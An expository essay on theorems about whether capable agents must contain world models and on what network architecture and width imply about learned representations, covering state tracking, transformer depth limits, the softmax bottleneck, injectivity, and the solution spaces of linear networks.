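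If p is 0.75, the right bet wins with probability 0.75 and the wrong one with probability 0.25. An agent that makes the wrong bet with probability w therefore wins with probability 0.75 − 0.5w. Its regret is 0.5w/0.75, or two-thirds of w. In general, regret equals w × 4m/(1 + 2m), where the margin m is the distance between p and ½. If every bet has a margin of at least 0.25 and average regret is 0.05, the agent's average probability of betting wrong is at most 0.05 ÷ ⅔ = 7.5 per cent. If only half the bets have such a margin, the limit for those bets is 15 per cent. Close bets reveal very little, because an agent that always takes the wrong side of a 51–49 bet has a regret of less than 4 per cent.

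The tests must also include both likely and unlikely events. If every event had a probability of 0.75, an agent could bet "yes" every time with no regret and no knowledge of its situation, as in the example of the always-closed shutter.

The result about memory follows easily. Suppose the agent's bets depend on its history only through a memory state M, and two histories leave M in the same state. Suppose also that, for some test, the event has probability 0.75 or more after the first history and 0.25 or less after the second. The agent bets "yes" with the same probability q after both histories, because M is the same. It is wrong with probability 1 − q after the first and q after the second, which averages to ½. Each wrong bet has a regret of at least ⅔, so the agent's average regret over the pair is at least ½ × ⅔ = ⅓.

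An agent with low regret can therefore make this mistake only occasionally. Suppose a pair of histories and a test are drawn at random from the evaluation. If regret, averaged over both histories and all tests, is 0.05, then the chance that the memory merges the pair and the test needs opposite bets is at most 15 per cent. This limit applies to combinations of pairs and tests, so it depends heavily on which tests the evaluator chooses. If only one test in a hundred separates two histories, an agent can merge them every time with very little increase in regret.

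Using averages also weakens the guarantee on what one can recover about a fully observed world. In the theorem about general agents, the bound on the error shrinks to zero as the goals get deeper, even at a fixed failure rate. Nayebi's bound on the average error never falls below the average regret, however deep the goals, because an agent with low average regret can still be completely wrong about a small share of transitions.

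Nayebi's theorem about agreement between agents assumes more than competence. Each history has a list of answers, one for each test. The answer is "yes" if the event's probability is at least ½ plus the chosen margin, "no" if it is at most ½ minus that margin, and "too close" otherwise. The theorem assumes that two agents' regret shrinks to zero and that neither agent's memory separates histories with the same list. It also assumes that, for any two histories with different lists, at least one test in the evaluation has the answer "yes" for one history and "no" for the other. Under these conditions, the two memories group the histories in the same way, and each is an invertible recoding of the other. For example, one agent might store "wet" and "dry" where the other stores 17 and −4.

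Competence alone doesn't guarantee the second condition. An agent that also remembers what colour the door was can bet just as well, and no recoding of the other agent's memory could supply the colour. The recoding also doesn't have to preserve distances or directions, so the theorem could explain at most part of any convergence between large models. Another of Nayebi's results is that if the tests come in separate blocks, an agent with low regret must remember the distinctions that each block needs. Nayebi calls this "informational modularity", but it doesn't imply that the memory has separate parts. Nayebi also shows that if the right bet depends on a lasting condition, such as whether an animal is hungry, the memory must track that condition when it affects the bet. Nayebi compares such variables to functional building blocks of emotion and says explicitly that this is a claim about functional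 organisation, not experience.

### Why bets don't reveal probabilities

An agent that makes every bet correctly may still not reveal the probabilities behind its bets. Nayebi proves this with a very small world. The agent first sees a blank screen, which will then show zeros forever with probability r, where r is more than ½, and ones forever otherwise. The agent's actions don't affect what the screen shows. One such world might have an r of 0.6 and another an r of 0.9. Both have only two possible futures, so any event the agent can bet on falls into one of four classes.

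| Futures in which the event happens | Probability if r = 0.6 | Probability if r = 0.9 | Best bet in both worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros only | 0.6 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Ones only | 0.4 | 0.1 | No |
| Both | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | No |

The best bets are identical in the two worlds, so even a complete record of perfect betting can't distinguish 0.6 from 0.9. An agent could therefore bet perfectly without a state that corresponds to either number. The full list of probabilities for all the tests, which Nayebi calls the predictive state, contains more information than such bets require.

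Different questions can recover the event's probability. If the agent chooses between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and that chance is varied, the point where the agent switches reveals the probability. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical (root-mean-square) error is at most 0.05. With an average regret of 0.05, the limit rises to about 0.32, which is larger than the error from always guessing ½ if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The goals of Richens and colleagues work in much the same way, with the count k in place of the lottery. An agent needs exact probabilities only if it faces questions that depend on them.

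### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem about general agents in a different direction. The agent must still be competent at every goal in the set, but it may now choose at random, provided its failure rate is below ½. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two opening moves always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, yet its choices reveal nothing about the world. Below the limit the method still works, but with a larger error. For 50 attempts, a failure rate of 0.1 and a probability of 0.5, the error bound is about 0.12 instead of 0.075.

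Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. Suppose a perfect agent must choose between getting outcome s′ once and avoiding it several times in a row. If it prefers avoiding s′ seven times to getting it once, but prefers getting it once to avoiding it eight times, the probability of s′ must lie between about 0.188 and 0.203. Each of these goals joins only two sequences, while the goals in the original proof join a very large number.

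The theorem still holds if the agent sees only part of the state. Even if all the states look the same to it, a competent agent's choices reveal the transition probabilities. Cifuentes explains that this is because the goals refer to the true states. There is no time limit, so the agent can move at random until it has made its 50 attempts, and it may succeed without noticing. It needs knowledge of the world only for its first move.

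So the result depends on an odd set of goals. Cifuentes points out that an agent whose goals concern only what it observes doesn't have to know the underlying world, which is obvious if all its observations are identical. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. For agents that can't see the whole state, Nayebi's version is probably more useful, because it requires only predictions of future observations.

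### How far an ant is from its nest

Piantadosi and Gallistel, in *Formalising the role of behaviour in neuroscience* (2024), apply the same kind of reasoning to animals. They develop a method for proving from an organism's behaviour that certain neural representations exist. Their example is an ant that can determine how far it is from its nest. They argue that, under a few simple conditions, this ability logically implies neural structures isomorphic to the natural numbers, meaning structures that match the numbers one for one and preserve the relations between them. They generalise the result to arbitrary behaviours and representations.

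In a simplified case, an ant walks straight out from its nest, one step at a time, and must be able to walk exactly the same number of steps back from wherever it stops. Different distances require different walks home, so the ant must be in a different internal state at each distance. Each step outwards must also turn the state for n steps into the state for n + 1. These linked states form a copy of the counting numbers, up to the furthest distance the ant can manage.

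The copy could be a chemical concentration, a pattern of firing or a row of switches, because an isomorphism depends only on how the states relate to one another. Gallistel has argued elsewhere, more specifically, that explaining certain elementary abilities requires an addressable memory that the brain can write to and read from, and that the mechanisms known to neuroscience couldn't plausibly provide one. *Dead Reckoning in the Desert Ant* defends neural network models of the ant against this argument. Both sides could accept that the ant's states must correspond to distances and still disagree about the mechanism that stores those distances.

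### From the policy to the network

Richens and colleagues' theorem is about an agent's policy. A network's policy is a function of its activations (its hidden states), so they conclude that the activations of any sufficiently capable and general agent must encode a world model. This is true of the activations for all the goals taken together, but not necessarily of the activations at any one moment.

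For example, an agent could store its opening moves in a table. For the transition with probability 0.5, the table has 51 entries, one for each k from 0 to 50. The first 25 are "more than k" and the rest are "at most k". After its opening move the agent acts at random, which is good enough for these goals. The agent meets the premise for this set of goals, and a researcher can infer the probability from where the entries change. But no entry contains the number 0.5. When the agent receives a goal, it looks up one entry, and its hidden state might hold only the goal, its current position and the chosen move. A probe that reads one hidden state at a time would then find no world model, even though a researcher could compute one from the policy. The agent also never uses such a model to plan.

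A table for every goal would be enormous, and a trained network probably learns something more compact. The reasons to expect this are the network's limited size and the way it learns, but the theorem has no assumptions about either.

Nayebi's result about memory comes closer to locating the information. In it, the memory depends only on the history, and the question comes afterwards, so one memory state has to serve every possible question. In a recurrent network that reads a history and then a question, this memory is the hidden state just before the question. In a transformer, it is everything stored for the positions before the question. If the question comes first, either network can discard whatever that question doesn't need.

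Even then, the theorem requires only that the distinctions be present. An invertible recoding can scramble them so that no linear probe can read them. Some small transformers do encode the probabilities of hidden states linearly, but that is an empirical finding and doesn't follow from these theorems.

The researchers who proved the theorems accept most of these limits. Richens and colleagues leave open whether the agent plans with the model and what it knows in any deeper sense. They aim to recover the environment's actual dynamics, not the agent's own model. Recovering that model would require the further assumption that the agent acts nearly optimally according to it. Their method needs only the agent's choices, so it works without access to the activations. They note, however, that it may miss knowledge that a probe could find, for example when an agent has a good model but plans badly.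 Nayebi defines a predictive world model as any internal mechanism sufficient to determine or approximate the probabilities of the test events, which includes a table as well as a simulation.

Richens and colleagues also criticise the evidence from interventions. They argue that assuming a network's behaviour will change to match an altered representation of the world is close to assuming a causal world model from the start, so the reasoning could be circular. This criticism applies to anyone who assumes the match, but a researcher who alters the representation and observes a matching change in behaviour has learned something about that network.

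### Measuring competence

These theorems all show that an agent has certain information if it is competent enough. Only measurement can establish that a particular agent is competent enough. Richens and colleagues regard starting from competence as an advantage over theories that assume agents have world models, because "competence can be measured". That seems fair, although competence is harder to measure than it may sound.

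An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions. With 50 attempts and 51 values of k for each transition, there are 102,000 either-or goals. Suppose an evaluator draws 300 of them at random, and the agent makes the right opening move every time. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the agent could still make the wrong move on up to about 1 per cent of all the goals, or roughly a thousand. Such a test can support the claim about average performance that Nayebi's theorems need, but it can't establish the competence at every goal that the other theorems require.

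The evaluator must also know the best possible performance. An agent that wins 70 per cent of its bets has a regret of about 0.07 if a perfect agent would win 75 per cent, but about 0.26 if a perfect agent would win 95 per cent. Working out the best possible performance generally requires the probabilities of the events, so the evaluator needs a good world model before testing whether the agent has one. This is easy in a simulator, where the programmer chose the probabilities, but nobody knows them for most real tasks. Comparing the agent with the best agent found so far gives only a lower limit on its regret, and the theorems need an upper limit.

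## Theorems about architecture and size

The theorems about agents apply to agents of any design, so they can't explain why two designs that do the same job represent different things. A theorem that explains this has to assume something about the design.

### Reading one symbol at a time

A device reads a string of a's and b's one symbol at a time, keeps only its current state, and must be able to report at any point whether the number of a's so far is divisible by 3. It must be in different states after "a" and "aa", even though the correct answer is no for both, because another a would bring the counts to two and three, which require different answers.

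Two beginnings are equivalent if every continuation leads to the same answer for both. The beginnings here fall into three classes of equivalent beginnings, one for each remainder. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s that the number of classes is the smallest number of states such a device can have, and that the smallest devices are all identical apart from the names of their states. If there are infinitely many classes, as with correctly nested brackets, no finite number of states is enough.

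A recurrent network is a device of this kind, so its hidden state must separate the three classes. It may separate more than three, since a device that tracks the number of a's modulo 6 works just as well with six states. The constraint is weaker at the end of the input. If the string always has 100 symbols and the answer is required only after the last one, the final state needs just two values, yes and no.

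A transformer does not need to keep a running count, because its last position can attend to the whole string. For the string "abaaba", attention can average a 1 for each a and a 0 for each b, which gives 4/6. Multiplying by the length gives 4, and the layer's feed-forward step, which processes each position separately, can turn 4 into 1, its remainder after division by 3. One layer is therefore enough, although its feed-forward step has to be wider for longer strings. The Myhill-Nerode constraint applies only to the states at all positions taken together, which satisfy it trivially.

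### Shortcuts through a long sequence

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied how many layers a transformer needs to track the state of a finite-state device over T symbols. A transformer that imitates a recurrent network, with one update per layer, needs T layers. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than T, and they proved that every finite-state device has a shortcut whose depth grows only as log T and whose width depends on the number of states, not on T.

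The network combines changes of state instead of computing the states in order. In the example, reading a means "add 1" and reading b means "add 0", so the stretch "abaa" means "add 3", which is the same as "add 0" when only the remainder matters. As in the pairwise method for parity, each layer doubles the length of the stretches, so after seven layers a stretch can cover 128 symbols. A middle layer therefore represents how a stretch of text would change any starting state. Probing that layer for the state at a position late in the text might fail, even though the network's answers are all correct.

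Many devices have shortcuts of fixed depth. Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in 1965 that any finite-state device can be broken into simpler parts, a little like factorising a whole number into primes. If the parts are all counters that wrap round and memory cells that can be reset, a transformer can handle each part in one layer, and the total depth doesn't depend on T. Liu and colleagues proved that two layers are enough to track a walker in a corridor who steps left or right and stays put at the end walls, however long the corridor or the walk. The devices without a known fixed-depth shortcut contain something like the set of all reorderings of five objects.

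These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but they do not guarantee that training finds them. Liu and colleagues therefore trained shallow transformers to simulate a wide variety of automata, and ordinary training did find shortcuts. However, these shortcuts generalised poorly to sequence lengths not in the training data, and they did worse than recurrent networks when the training signal was limited.

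### Two algorithms for the same task

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked inside models that had learned such a task. Each model read a sequence of 100 reshufflings of three or five objects and had to give the order of the objects after each one. Most of the experiments started with Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text.

The researchers first worked out what probes and patching would show under several possible algorithms. A sequential algorithm performs one update per layer. A parallel algorithm handles the whole sequence at once in a fixed number of layers. An associative algorithm combines neighbouring stretches, as in the logarithmic shortcut. In a parity-associative algorithm, early layers compute the reordering's parity (whether it takes an even or an odd number of swaps). This rules out half the possible orders,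 and later layers combine stretches to determine which of the remaining orders is correct.

The trained models fell into two groups, one matching the associative algorithm and the other the parity-associative one. Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential or parallel algorithms, even for three objects, where a fixed-depth solution exists. Some models that differed only in the order of their training data ended up in different groups.

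A linear probe recovers the parity from fairly early layers in the parity-associative models, but only at the last layer or not at all in the associative models. Yet the associative models do compute the final order, which determines the parity. The geometry of the hidden states can explain how a model can represent the order without a linear probe being able to recover the parity. With three objects, the parity-associative models place the six orders at the corners of a triangular prism, with the even orders at one end and the odd orders at the other. If the six orders instead lay at the corners of a hexagon, alternating between even and odd, a linear probe could pick out any single order but couldn't separate even from odd, because the even orders and the odd orders both average to the centre.

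The task and architecture therefore don't require readable parity. How often it appears depends on the training. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms. Pythia models tended towards the associative algorithm if they had first learned from ordinary text and towards the parity-associative one if they hadn't. Training a model on parity first pushed it towards the parity-associative algorithm. This is a learned inductive bias, which the network acquires in earlier training and brings to later learning. The associative models generally handled longer sequences better, so a bias towards the parity-associative algorithm is a disadvantage here.

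Li and colleagues caution that a model that runs the associative algorithm must show the matching pattern, but a model that runs a different algorithm might show it too. The experiments are therefore better at ruling algorithms out than at establishing which one a model runs.

### Depth limits and an unproved conjecture

Whether a transformer of fixed depth can track five objects over sequences of any length depends on an open question about circuits, the networks of logic gates that complexity theorists use to measure how hard a problem is. The class NC¹ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows as the logarithm of the input length. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size whose gates can take a majority vote over many inputs.

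David Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. A transformer with fixed depth, polynomial width and about log T bits of precision can solve only problems in TC⁰. If such a transformer could track five objects over any length, every problem in NC¹ would also be in TC⁰. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ, so they expect that no such transformer exists, but nobody has proved this. Liu and colleagues therefore state their limit with the condition "unless TC⁰ = NC¹".

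Whether TC⁰ equals NC¹ still appears to be open, although AI systems settled many old questions in complexity theory in 2026. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 families of results in theoretical computer science as of 7 October, and none separates TC⁰ from NC¹. In November, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about circuits that add and multiply numbers. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result doesn't imply even the corresponding separation for ordinary logic circuits.

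The conjecture concerns what happens as sequences grow without limit, so it has limited relevance to any one model. If each layer doubles the length of the stretches, 17 layers are enough for 100,000 reshufflings, so a model that fails on a few hundred is failing for some other reason. Difficulty also depends on the kind of state. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) separates tasks in which each update only writes a value, like a switch that sets a light to on or off, from harder ones in which the variables interact.

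Writing out reasoning steps changes the limit because each token the model writes starts another pass through all its layers. To track five objects, the model can write down their order after each reshuffling, then read the latest order and the next reshuffling. Each pass performs one update, so a model of fixed depth can handle 1,000 reshufflings in 1,000 passes. The model then works like a recurrent network that keeps its state in the text. If it reads nothing else about the past, the Myhill-Nerode constraint applies to what it writes. Liu and colleagues found that transformers easily learn this solution when trained on written steps with a bias towards recent tokens. Without that bias, the model can still look back at the original input, so it doesn't have to rely on the steps it has written.

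### One attention layer or two

Some limits on depth have been proved without relying on a conjecture. In the induction task, a model must find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol and output the symbol that followed it. After "A B C A", the answer is B. Two layers can do this easily. In the first layer, each position copies the symbol before it. In the second, the last position finds a position whose copied symbol matches its own symbol and takes the symbol there.

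Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer transformer would have to be far larger than a two-layer one to solve the task. Their proof uses a game in which Alice has a list of k bits and Bob has the number of one place in the list. Alice sends Bob a single message, and Bob must name the bit at that place. The message needs at least k bits. If it were shorter, two different lists would produce the same message, and Bob would be wrong about one of them at a place where they differ.

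Now suppose that a one-layer transformer solves the induction task. Alice and Bob build a string in which her bits alternate with his symbols. His symbols are all 0 except for a question mark just before the bit he wants, and the string ends with another question mark. The correct final output is the bit Bob wants. Each attention head takes a weighted average over the string, and in a single layer each symbol's contribution depends only on that symbol, its position and the final question mark. Alice can therefore compute her half of each average and send it to Bob with its total weight. Bob combines it with his own half and runs the rest of the transformer.

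Alice's message consists of about m numbers for each of h heads, where m is the dimension of the hidden states. If the transformer stores numbers to p bits, the message's length is proportional to h × m × p. The message must be at least k bits long, and k is about half the string's length n, so h × m × p must grow at least in proportion to n. With two layers, h and m can stay constant while p grows as log n. The argument fails in this case because the first layer can mix each of Alice's bits with Bob's adjacent symbol, and then neither Alice nor Bob can compute a half alone.

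This constraint is necessary but loose at practical sizes. For a layer with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, Alice's message in the proof is roughly 600,000 bits, so the proof rules out such a layer only for inputs longer than about 1.2 million symbols. Sanford and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which one-layer transformers were hard to train on the task and two-layer ones were not. For inputs of ordinary length, that difficulty must come from training or from a tighter limit that nobody has proved.

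*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are also enough when the model must match the last k symbols, for any k, rather than only the last one. These results show that a two-layer model can use the copy-and-match method, but they don't show that it has to.

### Hidden width and output probabilities

The width of the last hidden state limits which predictions a language model can make. The model has a list of d weights u for each word w in its vocabulary, where d is the width of the last hidden state h. It turns the weighted sums into probabilities, so that

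log p(w | x) = u_w · h(x) − c(x),

where c(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for input x add up to 1. Imagine a table of these logarithms with a row for every input and a column for every word. Its rank, the number of independent columns from which one can build all the others, is at most d + 1. Zhilin Yang and colleagues named this limit the softmax bottleneck in 2018.

Suppose that d is 2 and the vocabulary is north, south, east and west, with weights (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The weights for north and south cancel, as do those for east and west, so for every input

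p(north) × p(south) = p(east) × p(west).

The model can still make any of the four words the most probable, but it can't make north and south both likely and east and west both unlikely. Probabilities of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, for example, would make the left side of the equation 0.2025 and the right side 0.0025. Different weights could allow that prediction, but any weights for four words in two dimensions impose some equation of this kind. A third dimension can remove it. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so its predictions satisfy at least about 124,000 independent equations, whatever its training data. Whether these equations make its predictions worse depends on the text it has to predict.

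The formula also makes the difference in log-probability between any two words linearly readable from the last hidden state. No similar guarantee exists for earlier layers or for quantities that aren't part of the prediction.

### How many features fit

Many interpretability researchers assume that a hidden state is a sum of directions, one for each feature present in the input, such as "mentions a cat". A layer of d numbers can hold at most d directions at right angles to each other, but more can fit if they're only nearly at right angles and few features are present at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) worked out the number that can fit in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*.

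Suppose each input contains at most k of m possible features. A linear probe for one feature also picks up a little of every other feature present, so to keep the total error small, each of these contributions must be no larger than about 1/k of the permitted error. Garg and colleagues prove that a width proportional to k² log m is enough, and that a width of at least about (k²/log k) × log(m/k) is necessary. With a more complicated decoder, a width proportional to k log(m/k) is enough.

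Under the first formula, going from a thousand possible features to a million only doubles the sufficient width, but going from 10 features present at once to 20 quadruples it. With the more complicated decoder, the latter change doesn't quite double it. A network therefore needs more width if its features must be easy to read and not just present. Adding a bias and a non-linear step to the end of each probe makes little difference. The formulas leave out constants that depend on the permitted error, so they don't give a number of features for any particular model.

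The direction that represents a feature in the hidden state can differ from the direction a probe uses to read it. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to the hidden state and "happy" adds (1, 1). Although these directions are only 45 degrees apart, the probe (1, −1) reads "cat" perfectly and ignores "happy", while the probe (0, 1) does the reverse. But a researcher who added the "cat" probe's direction to a hidden state to make the text more about cats would also lower the "happy" reading by 1.

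These results describe what could fit if features are directions, but they don't establish that a trained model stores its information that way, or how many features it stores.

### Different prompts, different states

The Myhill-Nerode theorem gives the fewest distinctions that a recurrent state can keep. Transformer language models appear to keep every distinction between prompts. Most are decoder-only, meaning that each position receives information only from earlier ones. For these models, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts lead to different hidden states at the last position, with probability one over the random starting weights.

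For any two fixed prompts, the squared distance between their last hidden states is a function of the model's weights. If every step of the model is analytic (a strong form of smoothness), this function is too, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights with no volume. A single choice of weights that separates the two prompts shows that it isn't zero everywhere. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one by making an attention head focus on the first token where the prompts differ. Random starting weights therefore have probability zero of making the two states coincide. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it into a set with no volume, so the result still holds after any finite number of training steps.

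The proof assumes exact real numbers, which computers don't use. Llama-3.1-8B's last hidden state has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each, and a token from its vocabulary takes about 17 bits. There are therefore more prompts of around 3,900 tokens than possible states, so some prompts must share a state. Such collisions seem very hard to find. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the states for 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found none in any of the models they tested. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports none at full precision or when the hidden states are rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits.

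Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts from hidden states. At each position in turn, their algorithm tries tokens until the model produces the observed state. In one test, it recovered all 100 of the 20-token prompts exactly. It needs the states at every position, and recovering a prompt efficiently from the last state alone remains unsolved. The algorithm also has to run the model repeatedly, so its success does not show that the information is easy to read from the states.

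Even when two prompts call for the same prediction, the last state differs between them. Nayebi's theorem about agreement between agents assumes that their memories contain no such unneeded distinctions, so it doesn't apply to these models as it stands. A version for real models would have to ignore differences too small to matter.

The theorem also covers untrained models. A transformer with random weights already has a different state for every prompt, so its state contains the remainder of the a's, the order of the five objects and everything else that the prompt determines. Finding that information in a trained model is therefore not evidence that the model learned it. Nikolaou and colleagues are right that a probe's failure isn't due to missing information. But a powerful enough probe would recover anything the prompt determines, so the limits on the probe matter a great deal.

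*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how the proof extends to output probabilities, so that different prompts almost surely give at least slightly different predictions. To show that a model uses some information, one therefore has to show that changing that information alters the prediction by more than a trivial amount. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes as open how the recoverable information is arranged in a hidden state and how it relates to the directions the model uses for prediction.

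## Theorems about every network that fits the same data

The theorems about depth and width mostly concern what a network design can't do. When a design can do the task, researchers can instead describe every setting of the weights that fits the data and look for what those settings have in common. Any property they all share is necessary for fitting the data with that design. If a property varies among them, only inductive bias can explain why a trained network has it.

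Nobody can describe all the solutions for a large network, so the theorems cover very simple networks, a restricted kind of transformer, or only the last hidden state of a larger model.

### Every solution of a two-layer linear network

Braun and colleagues give a complete description for networks with two layers and no non-linear step. Such a network computes W₂W₁x, where the matrix W₁ holds the weights into the hidden layer, W₂ holds the readout weights, and the hidden state is h = W₁x. Unless the hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output, the network has the smallest possible squared error exactly when

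W₂W₁Σ_xx = Σ_yx.

Here Σ_xx describes how the input numbers vary together across the training examples, and Σ_yx describes how the targets vary with the inputs. The condition constrains only the product W₂W₁, so replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, turns one solution into another. The hidden state changes from h to Qh, but the output stays the same because the Q⁻¹ in the new readout cancels Q.

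Suppose a network with two hidden units has to copy the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) to its output. With the smallest possible weights, the hidden states can be (1, 0) and (0, 1). Applying Q = diag(10, 0.1), which multiplies the first hidden number by 10 and the second by 0.1, changes them to (10, 0) and (0, 0.1). Another Q, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0.1), changes the original states to (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). All three networks copy perfectly, but their similarity matrices, which hold the inner products of the hidden states, are very different.

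| | Smallest weights | Q = diag(10, 0.1) | Q with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input with itself | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Second input with itself | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| First input with second | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of squared weights | 4 | 200.02 | 203.01 |

In the last column, the two inputs look almost identical in the hidden layer, yet the network gives them entirely different outputs. The elephant is an extreme example of the same freedom. The task in that example links items to their places in a hierarchy, but the elephant's similarity matrix, which has plenty of structure, shows no trace of that hierarchy.

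In every solution, Q may stretch, shrink or mix the input directions that the targets depend on, but it can't map any of them to zero. Because the readout is linear, every best-fitting network keeps the relevant information in a linearly readable form. The hidden layer may or may not represent input directions that don't matter for the task.

The four classes of solution differ in what else they minimise. We can compare them by adding a third number to each input in the copying task and setting it to 0 in every training example.

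| Class | What it minimises besides the error | Effect of a non-zero third number | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Can change the output | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | Size of the overall map W₂W₁ | Can enter a wide enough hidden layer, but not the output | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | Size of the hidden states for the training inputs, plus size of W₂ | Can change the output | Unique |
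| Minimum weight norm | Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | None | Unique |

The two unique matrices can differ. Suppose the first input is (2, 0) instead of (1, 0), and its target is still (1, 0). In the minimum-representation-norm solution, both hidden states have squared length 1, so their similarities match those of the targets. In the minimum-weight-norm solution, the first hidden state has squared length 2, because this solution's similarity matrix also depends on the inputs.

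Braun and colleagues looked for a practical advantage that might push networks towards the last two classes. Neither low error on new data nor robustness to input noise does this, because both depend only on W₂W₁, and many different hidden layers can give the same product. Robustness to input noise favours a small W₂W₁, and so the least-squares solutions, but their similarity matrices are still almost arbitrary.

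Noise in the weights is different because it disturbs W₁ and W₂ separately. Large readout weights amplify errors in the hidden state, and large hidden states amplify errors in the readout. If every weight in the copying networks shifts at random with a standard deviation of 0.01, the expected squared error is about 0.0004 for the network with the smallest weights and about 0.02 for the other two. Braun and colleagues prove that, with noise scaled to the sizes of the inputs and outputs, only minimum-representation-norm solutions minimise the expected error. A network that is as robust as possible to weight noise must therefore have a task-specific similarity matrix.

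If a network's expected error only has to be close to the minimum, its representations can vary more. With Q = diag(1.2, 1/1.2), the copying network's expected error is only 7 per cent above the minimum, but the first input's similarity with itself is twice the second input's. Braun and colleagues also describe the preference for robust solutions as an inductive bias, which a penalty on large weights might supply, rather than as a general principle.

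A good linear fit between two networks' hidden states is weak evidence that the networks compute the same function. Braun and colleagues moved networks at random through the set of solutions and used linear regression to predict one network's hidden states from another's. When the two networks computed different functions, the predictions were best when made from a least-squares solution, because its hidden states also carried information irrelevant to its task.

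Networks with a non-linear step have similar freedom, although nobody has a complete description of their solutions. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted the weights until its hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. Other changes preserve the output exactly, such as doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones, or adding units with no outgoing effect. Most of these changes made the network more sensitive to weight noise, as in the linear case.

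Ordinary training from small starting weights had given the digit network hidden states that reflected the digit classes. The elephants prove that the task didn't require this, but they aren't evidence that training would ever produce an elephant. (Researchers have explained the regular structure of networks that do modular addition in a similar way, by adding the requirement that the right answer win by the largest possible margin.)

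### Nested brackets and the balance condition

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied the same method to transformers that read nested brackets. After "([]{", the only closing bracket that can come next is "}", because it has to match the most recent bracket still open. A textbook program keeps the open brackets in a stack, adding each new one to the top and removing it when it closes. Earlier researchers had found attention patterns that resembled a stack, with each position attending mostly to the most recent open bracket.

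Wen and colleagues studied two-layer transformers in which the first layer's output at each position depends only on the bracket's type and nesting depth. When the string so far ends in a closing bracket q, the second layer gives each earlier bracket b a score s(b, q) and adds up the brackets' vectors v_b, each weighted in proportion to e^s(b, q). It then rescales the sum to a fixed length, and a feed-forward step turns the result into a prediction.

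A closed pair of brackets has no effect on what may come next, so a perfect model's predictions must stay the same however many such pairs the string contains. Suppose an open round bracket contributes (1, 0), an open square bracket contributes (−1, 0), and each closed pair adds (0, 0.1). After 100 closed pairs, the totals are (1, 10) and (−1, 10), which rescale to length 1 as about (0.1, 0.995) and (−0.1, 0.995). After 10,000 pairs, the rescaled totals are about (0.001, 1) and (−0.001, 1). Because the feed-forward step is continuous, it eventually makes almost the same prediction for both strings, although one needs a closing round bracket and the other a closing square one.

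The remainder must therefore be zero. For an opening bracket o and its matching closing bracket c, this means

e^s(o, q) v_o + e^s(c, q) v_c = 0.

The two vectors must point in opposite directions, and s(o, q) − s(c, q) must equal the logarithm of |v_c|/|v_o|. That logarithm doesn't depend on q, so the difference between the attention scores of an opening bracket and its partner must be the same whichever closing bracket comes last. Wen and colleagues call this constraint the balance condition.

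A model must have balanced attention if it predicts optimally at every length and every bracket's vector still contributes something after the layer subtracts its mean. Balanced attention isn't sufficient, because the feed-forward step can still be useless. But if the first layer's vectors for the different brackets at each depth are linearly independent, then for any balanced attention scores, some choice of the remaining weights makes the model predict perfectly. The construction that shows this uses a feed-forward step with six layers and enough width.

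Uniform attention, which gives every earlier position the same weight, satisfies the condition because every difference in scores is zero. The vectors must then carry all the information about the brackets. Each opening bracket can add a vector for its type and depth, and its partner can subtract the same vector. After "([]{", the square brackets have cancelled, leaving a multiple of "round at depth 1" plus "curly at depth 2". The feed-forward step finds the deepest entry and predicts "}" as the closing bracket. This total contains the whole stack, but a plot of the attention pattern would show only equal weights.

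The model also needs a start symbol. Without one, a uniform average is the same for "(" and "((". *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes a simpler version for a single type of bracket, in which uniform attention averages +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one. Dividing by the length doesn't change the sign, so the model can still detect when closing brackets outnumber opening ones. The *Cookbook* adds that trained transformers learn to simulate this algorithm.

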